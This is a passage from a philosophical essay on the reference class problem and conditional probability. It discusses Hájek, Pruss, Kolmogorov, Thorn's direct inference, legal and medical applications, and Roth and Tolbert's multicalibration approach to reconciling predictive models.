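The second axiom is the multiplication rule. If an urn holds three white balls and seven black ones, the probability of drawing two black balls without replacement is 7/10 × 6/9, or 7/15. The third lets us swap two conditions if each is certain given the other. The fourth is a convention that lets us avoid writing exceptions.

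Pruss recovers the unconditional probability P(A) as P(A | Ω). If we put Ω in place of C, the second axiom becomes

P(A ∩ B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

When P(A) is above zero, we can divide by it to get the ratio formula. The formula is therefore still a theorem, and every textbook calculation that uses it still works. When P(A) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0 × P(B | A), which is true whatever P(B | A) is. So the axioms allow the answer of 1/2 for the dart but do not require it. We get it from the symmetry between the two points.

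Taking conditional probability as basic also affects related concepts such as probabilistic independence, as Fitelson and Hájek (2017) argue in *Declarations of independence*. Textbooks usually count two events as independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. By that test, the dart's landing on 1/4 is independent of itself, because 0 = 0 × 0. Yet the probability that the dart lands on 1/4, given that it lands there, is 1, not 0.

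Recovering P(A) so easily may look awkward for Hájek. If the axioms assign a value to every pair of events, then P(X | Ω) has a value, and someone could claim that this is Smith's unconditional probability of survival. Hájek can reply that it is one more relative probability. In a study of a county, Ω is everyone in the county, and Smith has no special reason to prefer that class. Hájek has a cleaner answer if he uses Rényi's axioms, because they do not require Ω to be among the permitted conditions. For example, if a point on an infinite line lies between 0 and 10, we can say that the probability that it lies between 0 and 1 is 1/10, and we can do the same for any other finite stretch. But no probability distribution spreads evenly over the whole line, so these conditional probabilities are not derived from unconditional ones.

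### From relativity to the failure of the ratio

Kim (2012), in *The Reference-Class Problem and the Qua-Problem*, attributes to Hájek the claims that probability is relative to a reference class and that the ratio analysis is wrong. Hájek thinks these claims are closely related, but Kim argues that we should accept the first and reject the second.

Neither claim implies the other. Let W be the class of fifty-year-old men in Smith's county, and suppose that every probability must be relative to some such class. We can still define the probability of survival given consumption, relative to W, as 0.008 divided by 0.04, as the ratio analysis requires. Conversely, the ratio gives no value in the dart case, even though nobody disputes which class the dart belongs to or how its landing points are distributed.

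Hájek needs a further premise to get from relativity to the failure of the ratio analysis: that being relative to a class is the same as being conditional on it. Given that premise, "the probability of consumption, relative to W" is itself a conditional probability. The ratio then defines one conditional probability in terms of two others, so it cannot be an analysis of conditional probability. Easwaran accepts the premise for actual frequencies. But he treats a chance set-up or a person's mentality as background rather than as a condition, and if he is right, the premise fails for propensities and degrees of belief. The argument from relativity is therefore strongest against the frequentists, to whom Hájek first offered the all-conditional view as an escape. For the other interpretations, he has to rely on the examples of the dart, the election and Joe.

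Kim also argues that two reference classes can have the same members and still be different. On this view, the reference class problem is an instance of the "qua-problem", which concerns the description under which we consider a thing, such as Smith as an Englishman or Smith as a consumptive. If only frequencies matter, however, this distinction makes no numerical difference, because two classes with the same members have the same survival rate, as the third axiom requires.

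### Can every pair of events have a value?

Hájek objects to the ratio analysis largely because it leaves some conditional probabilities undefined. Easwaran has argued that no correct analysis can assign a conditional probability to every pair of events. If that is right, leaving some undefined is not in itself a fault.

The difficulty arises if a point lands at random on a perfectly spherical globe, with equal chances for equal areas. We then learn that it is on a particular circle through both poles, and we want the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator. If equal stretches of the circle are equally probable, the answer is 1/3, because 120 of its 360 degrees qualify. The point must be on some circle through the poles, and by the same reasoning our answer would be 1/3 whichever one we learned about. But half of the globe's surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so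 before learning anything our answer should be 1/2.

This mismatch could not arise with a finite number of alternatives, because the law of total probability makes the overall probability an average of the conditional ones. For the globe, we must either accept the mismatch, as Popper's axioms allow, or let the probability given a circle depend on the set of alternatives from which the circle came.

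Kolmogorov took the second course in the same 1933 treatise, making conditional probability relative to an experiment with a range of possible results. If the experiment reveals which circle through the poles the point is on, we look for a rule that gives each circle a probability and averages out correctly over every range of circles, and a constant value of 1/2 does so. If the same circle had instead come from a set of parallel circles, like the equator among the lines of latitude, the natural value would be 1/3.

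*Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* defends this as a satisfying analysis that probability theorists and Bayesian statisticians already rely on, though philosophers long ignored or dismissed it. It also suits how people use conditional probabilities. Easwaran observes that the conditions are usually the possible results of a test, a set of rival hypotheses or the actions open to someone, and exactly one of them will turn out to be true.

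Hájek grants that Kolmogorov's refinement gives the intuitive answers for the dart and the globe, but he objects that it still starts from unconditional probabilities and so does not help with the election or with Joe. Easwaran's point does not remove the original complaint either. That complaint requires only some pairs of events that clearly have a conditional probability and get none from the ratio, not a value for every pair, and Hájek remarked that one such case was all he needed. Still, Kolmogorov's approach complicates the comparison with reference frames, because "the probability given this circle" is as incomplete as "the passenger's speed" until someone specifies the experiment. Smith avoids this complication because consumption is common enough to have a probability above zero in any class he is likely to consult.

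### Infinite sums, comparisons and causes

Making conditional probability basic creates its own problem in infinite cases. Kolmogorov's system includes countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite lists of incompatible events. *Conditional Probability Is Not Countably Additive* argues that we must give this up if conditional probability is primitive. Suppose we spin a perfectly fair spinner and learn that the pointer stopped at some rational fraction of a full turn. These fractions can be put in an infinite list, and by symmetry they should all be equally probable. If each had the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough of them would add up to more than 1. So each has probability zero, and the infinite sum is 0, when countable additivity requires it to be 1. This will not trouble followers of de Finetti, who never accepted countable additivity.

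Pruss raises a different worry, that conditional probabilities leave out some of the facts about chance. They are attractive largely because they can distinguish between events of probability zero. A fair spinner has probability zero of stopping exactly on a multiple of five degrees, and likewise for a multiple of eight. But a full turn contains 72 multiples of five and 45 of eight, so given that the spinner stops on one or the other, a multiple of five is 1.6 times as probable. One might generalize this to compare any two events by supposing that at least one of them happens and seeing which is then more probable.

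Pruss shows that the rule fails. It correctly makes stopping on either of two named angles more likely than stopping on the first. Missing both should then be less likely than missing the first. But given that the pointer misses the first angle, it has probability 1 of missing the second as well, so the rule makes missing both and missing the first equally likely. Pruss then proves that no rule that uses only conditional probabilities and the logical relations between events, without arbitrary choices, can rank all events by likelihood, put every possible event above the impossible one and satisfy the standard axioms for such rankings. The result also covers rankings that leave some pairs of events uncompared, given a weak further assumption about how they treat a fair spinner.

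The theorem doesn't support the ratio analysis, because unconditional probabilities contain even less information about these cases. It is a problem only for the stronger idea that conditional probabilities capture everything there is to know about chance, and only for those who, like Pruss, count comparisons of likelihood as facts about chance.

Paul Humphreys's 1985 objection to propensity theories bears on the proposal more directly. It relies on the fact that conditional probabilities can be inverted. Suppose that Smith is equally likely to be consumptive or healthy, with survival chances of 0.2 and 0.8. Bayes's theorem then gives a probability of 0.8 that he was consumptive, given that he dies before sixty-one. This makes sense as a frequency or a degree of belief, but not as a propensity, because a propensity is a tendency to produce an outcome, and his death has no tendency to produce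 the illness that came before it. Humphreys concluded that propensities are not probabilities. *The propensity theory* (2007), which appeared in the same issue of *Synthese* as Hájek's paper, treats this and the reference class problem as the two problems facing the theory, and tries to solve both by restating the theory in terms of causal models.

Making conditional probability primitive doesn't remove Humphreys's difficulty, because the second axiom also allows inversion. P(A ∩ B | C) is the same whichever of A and B we take first, so

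P(A | C) × P(B | A ∩ C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B ∩ C),

and this is Bayes's theorem. A propensity theorist could avoid the unwanted inverses by treating the set-up as background, as Easwaran does, but then a propensity's dependence on its set-up is no longer a case of conditional probability. Going back to the ratio analysis would not help either, since Bayes's theorem follows from the ratio formula too.

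## Which conditional probability should guide us

Hájek concedes that a list of conditional probabilities does not help John Smith decide whether to buy life insurance. Suppose a policy pays £1,000 if he dies before sixty-one. Given that he is fifty, his chance of survival is 0.8 and the expected payout is £200. Given that he is consumptive, his chance is 0.2 and the expected payout is £800. If the insurer charges £500, Smith should refuse the policy if he relies on the first probability and buy it if he relies on the second.

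Smith wants to know the survival rate among consumptive men of fifty, but he can't work it out from the two rates he has. Suppose classes A and B have 100 members each, and 10 people belong to both. Sixty members of A survive and forty members of B. The 10 shared members could all survive, along with 50 of the other 90 in A and 30 of the other 90 in B. They could also all die, if 60 of the other 90 in A survive and 40 of the other 90 in B. The survival rate in the overlap could be anything from 0 to 1.

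A larger overlap would narrow the range of possible survival rates within it. If the classes shared 80 members, only 20 members of A would be outside the overlap, so at least 40 of A's 60 survivors would be inside it. B has only 40 survivors altogether, so exactly 40 of the 80 would survive, a rate of 0.5.

Counting can settle some cases in which the reference classes give conflicting probabilities. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only ten paid to enter. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay seems to be 0.99 if we class him as a spectator, 0.1 if we class him as a Scout and 0.33 if we class him as a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert present this as a conflict that the evidence leaves open. But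 nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he must have paid. Smith's case is unlikely to be settled this way, because survival rates for two classes usually come without a count of the people in both.

### From a class to an individual

Direct inference is the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn objects that Hájek's scepticism about it rests on peculiarities of Reichenbach's account, under which we should use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Later theories keep the preference for narrow classes but replace "reliable" with a more exact criterion.

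Henry Kyburg stated frequencies as intervals. On his theory, we use the interval for a narrower class rather than a wider one unless the narrower class's interval contains the wider one's. For example, if 25% of Californians have degrees, and we know only that between 10% and 40% of southern Californians do, we may use 25% for a southern Californian. The same rule keeps us from relying on the class that contains only Smith. Until we know whether he survives, we can say only that its survival rate is between 0 and 1, an interval that contains every other. This partly answers Hájek's complaint about vagueness, although the width of an interval estimated from a sample still depends on the confidence level we choose.

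Thorn found a case in which Kyburg's test goes wrong. Of all the balls in urns made by one company, 51% are red. A particular ball is in an urn of 100, and with no other information its probability of being red is 0.51. We then learn that 49 of the balls in that urn are white, so the proportion of red balls in it lies between 0 and 0.51. Since this interval contains 0.51, Kyburg's test keeps 0.51 as the probability, although the proportion in the urn is that high only if every ball that isn't white is red. Thorn asks instead whether we know more about the narrower class than we would about an arbitrary set of the same size from the wider class. Here we do, so the company-wide figure no longer applies.

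Any preference for narrow classes also faces the problem of gerrymandered ones. In Thorn's example, Flint is one of 100 dachshunds, of which 70 live at least twelve years. The class consisting of Flint and all the dachshunds that die younger has 30 members if Flint dies before twelve and 31 if he doesn't, so the proportion that reach twelve is either 0 or 1/31. This class is narrower than the class of dachshunds, but nobody should use it to predict Flint's lifespan.

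Kyburg and John Pollock excluded such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, roughly those that support generalisation, but they gave no criterion for projectability. Thorn argues that direct inference treats Flint as indistinguishable, in relevant respects, from the other members of the class, but we can calculate the gerrymandered figure only by separating him from the others, who we know all die young. Thorn therefore bars statistics that we can justify only by singling out the individual or a group containing him.

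These repairs support Thorn's complaint, because they show that direct inference can survive the faults in Reichenbach's wording, but they don't help with overlapping classes. Suppose we have no figures for dachshunds, which are both small-breed dogs and boarhounds, but know that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live at least twelve years. Kyburg and his co-author Teng would conclude that Flint's probability of living that long is between 0.4 and 0.6. Thorn finds this reasonable but doesn't defend it there, and says that we can always follow Reichenbach and suspend judgement. The interval limits our confidence about Flint, but the proportion of long-lived dachshunds could still be anything. An interval wouldn't help Smith much either. If it ran from 0.2 to 0.8, his policy would be worth between £200 and £800, which doesn't settle whether he should pay the £500 the insurer is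 asking.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, later proposed a single value. Take every pair made up of a small-breed dog and a boarhound in which both live to twelve or both die younger. If there are 100 dogs of each kind, both live to twelve in 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs and both die younger in 40 × 60 = 2,400. Flint paired with himself belongs to this class of pairs, which Thorn counts as more specific than either original class. Since the dogs are long-lived in half of the pairs, Flint's probability is 0.5. For rates r and s, the general formula is

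rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

Thorn's formula combines rates of 0.6 and 0.7 into about 0.78, which is higher than either. Thorn thinks this is right, because two separate signs of a long life should count for more than one. But whether a rate is a good sign depends on how it compares with the rate in the general population. Suppose that 90% of a country's fifty-year-olds live to sixty-one, but only 80% of those with either of two illnesses do. For a man with both, the formula gives 0.94, which is higher than the national rate, even though each illness lowers the odds of survival from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1. If each illness has the same proportional effect on people who have the other, the odds for a man with both are about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 0.64.

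Pollock's rival formula does include a background rate, but he took it from the set of all objects. Thorn objects that this gives peculiar results, since hardly any objects in the universe are, for example, gun owners. A sensible background rate would come from a narrower population, such as the country's fifty-year-olds, but choosing that population brings back the original problem.

Thorn also discusses a worry about counting one class twice. If the rates are 0.75 and 0.25, pairs give a probability of 0.5, but triples with two members from the second class give 0.25. He restores the answer of 0.5 by limiting how many members a group may have, but he admits that he knows of no direct and compelling argument for a limit. He argues indirectly that without a limit, similar constructions would defeat every direct inference.

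### Rival statistics in court

Lawyers have a financial interest in the choice of class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists the reference class problem among the challenges to using probability in legal proof. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk, which would get such a case to a jury in most American courts. She wants a low background risk, so she proposes the class of women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The defendant argues for a higher-risk class by pointing out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. A jury would reject an obviously irrelevant class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but no competent lawyer would propose one.

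In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), Cheng proposes choosing between classes as statisticians choose between models. A curve with too many bends fits the noise in the data and predicts new cases badly, while one with too few misses the real pattern. Similarly, a class can be too narrow or too broad. Statisticians have criteria that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity. Cheng concedes that nobody knows how to find the best model, but a court only has to decide which of two proposed classes is better.

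Even that comparison can depend on the criterion. Suppose that, among women who were not exposed to the spill, cancer develops in 20 of 100 who take supplements and 10 of 100 who don't. The plaintiff takes supplements, so her background risk is 20% if we estimate separate rates for the two groups and 15% if we pool them. Separate rates need one extra parameter and raise the logarithm of the data's probability by about 2.0. Akaike's information criterion, which Cheng's essay recommends among others, requires a rise of more than 1, so it favours separate rates. The Bayesian information criterion, another standard choice, requires about 2.6 for 200 cases, so it favours pooling. If her risk after exposure is 35%, the spill more than doubled her risk on the pooled figure but not on the separate one.

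Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts that Cheng's approach is workable but argues that its preference for simple models may lack a good theoretical basis. Some successful methods use complicated models but keep their predictions from varying too sharply between similar cases. He would first find features that are correlated with the outcome and don't duplicate one another. The ideal reference class then consists of the cases that share all the relevant features with the individual.

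He applies this to Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried through New York's JFK airport on seven earlier trips. The estimate was based on other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody had reason to think this affected how much heroin he carried. Franklin would let courts test such background beliefs by cross-examination rather than leave the whole question to a formula.

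Even when we choose the right features, Smith's difficulty remains if too few people share them all. Franklin borrows an example in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. There are no figures for Texan philosophers. Thorn's formula would give a probability of 0.5 that Jones is a millionaire, but Franklin calls the problem "unsolved" and thinks that any way of combining such conflicting estimates is unreliable.

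### One patient

A doctor who knows that 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years faces the same question about the next patient. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller argued in 2020 that the population figure may be a poor estimate of an individual's propensity, because the risk of a heart attack or stroke ranges from under 1% to over 50% across common subgroups. He recommended treating an individual's risk as a credence, or degree of belief. If the 3% figure is all the doctor knows, a credence of 3% is reasonable.

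Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, agrees about that case. But the patient may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete. Devanesan points out, citing Hájek, that calling the risk a credence doesn't help the doctor choose among the rates for these groups.

Devanesan recommends working out how the causes interact. Two drugs that each help on their own may help more together, cancel each other out or do harm, and separate trials of the two can't show which. Knowledge of how causes interact, which Venn relied on in the Madeira example, can replace missing statistics on an overlap. Devanesan holds that without evidence about the interaction, the doctor can't rationally adopt any credence. That is a hard conclusion for a patient who has to decide today, and Devanesan also says that anyone who needs to act needs a credence.

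### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert argue that hospitals and insurers are in a better position than Smith because they make thousands of predictions. They distinguish the individual reference class problem, which concerns one person's probability, from the reference class problem at scale, which concerns a model that assigns a probability to everyone. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need to return within twelve weeks, and sends nurses to visit those most at risk. If every prediction is somewhat arbitrary, the hospital might send nurses to very different people depending on which of two equally well-supported models it uses. Roth and Tolbert show that, with enough data, the hospital never has to accept such a disagreement between models.

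We can test a model without knowing any individual's probability. We take a class large enough to sample and compare the model's average prediction with the proportion of patients who return. The model is consistent with that class if the two differ by no more than a small tolerance, ε. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed how to make one model consistent with many overlapping classes, which they called multicalibration. But two models can pass the test on every class we check and still disagree about many patients.

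We can check the models on a new class drawn from the patients they disagree about. Suppose their predictions differ by more than ε for at least a fraction ε of patients. We can split these patients into two groups by which model gives the higher probability. The larger group contains at least a fraction ε/2 of all patients. Within it, the same model is always higher, so the two average predictions differ by more than ε. But the group has only one actual rate of return, so at least one model's average must miss it by more than ε/2.

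For example, let the average predictions in the group be 0.3 for model 1 and 0.5 for model 2, and suppose that 45% of the group return. Model 1 is too low by 0.15, so we add 0.15 to each of its predictions there. To see why this must make the model more accurate, let p be a prediction, let y be 1 if the patient returns and 0 otherwise, and let d be the amount we add. The new average squared error in the group is

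average of (p + d − y)² = average of (p − y)² + 2d × average of (p − y) + d².

The old predictions were too low by d on average, so the average of (p − y) is −d. The last two terms then sum to −2d² + d² = −d², so the squared error falls by d². In the example it falls by 0.0225 within the group, or by 0.00225 overall if the group is a tenth of all patients.

Each correction changes a prediction that is off by more than ε/2 on average, in a group that makes up at least ε/2 of the patients. Leaving aside sampling error, this lowers the overall squared error by more than ε³/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. The two models then differ by more than ε for at most a fraction ε of patients, and neither is less accurate than it was at the start.

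Roth and Tolbert illustrate how much correction and data are needed with two models whose squared error is at most 0.1. The hospital needs about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 cases, ignoring constant factors, to be 95% confident that the final predictions will agree to within 0.05 for 95% of patients. Neither number grows with the amount of information in each patient's record. Models trained in the usual way may still disagree, and in practice they often do, but the hospital can use their disagreement to improve them.

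Comparing models' predictions with outcomes is close to Reichenbach's advice to collect data on the overlap between reference classes. Suppose one model gives people in both A and B the survival rate for A, and another gives them the rate for B. The predictions differ only for those people, and enough outcomes from the overlap will show which model is further off. Ten people may be too few.

Smith may also be among the 5% of people for whom the corrected models' predictions still disagree. Even if the predictions agree for him, that doesn't establish his own probability. If both models give each of 1,000 people a 0.4 chance of survival and 400 survive, the predictions fit the group equally well whether everyone had that chance or 400 were certain to live and 600 certain to die. Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't solve the individual problem. Their guarantee also holds only for the population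 that supplies the data, and someone has to choose that population. Models corrected on a chest hospital's patients could still give Smith a different chance from models corrected on a whole county's residents.

### How later writers use the paper

Hájek's paper has 184 citations in Scopus, according to its Australian National University page. Roth and Tolbert cite it as a "modern treatment" of the problem and adapt its definition, while Cheng repeats its title to warn lawyers to examine the class behind every statistic. Devanesan relies on its argument against subjectivism. Thorn cites it mainly to disagree with it. All of them address how to choose or combine probabilities for use, which is the half of the problem Hájek left open. None builds on his proposal to make conditional probability basic.
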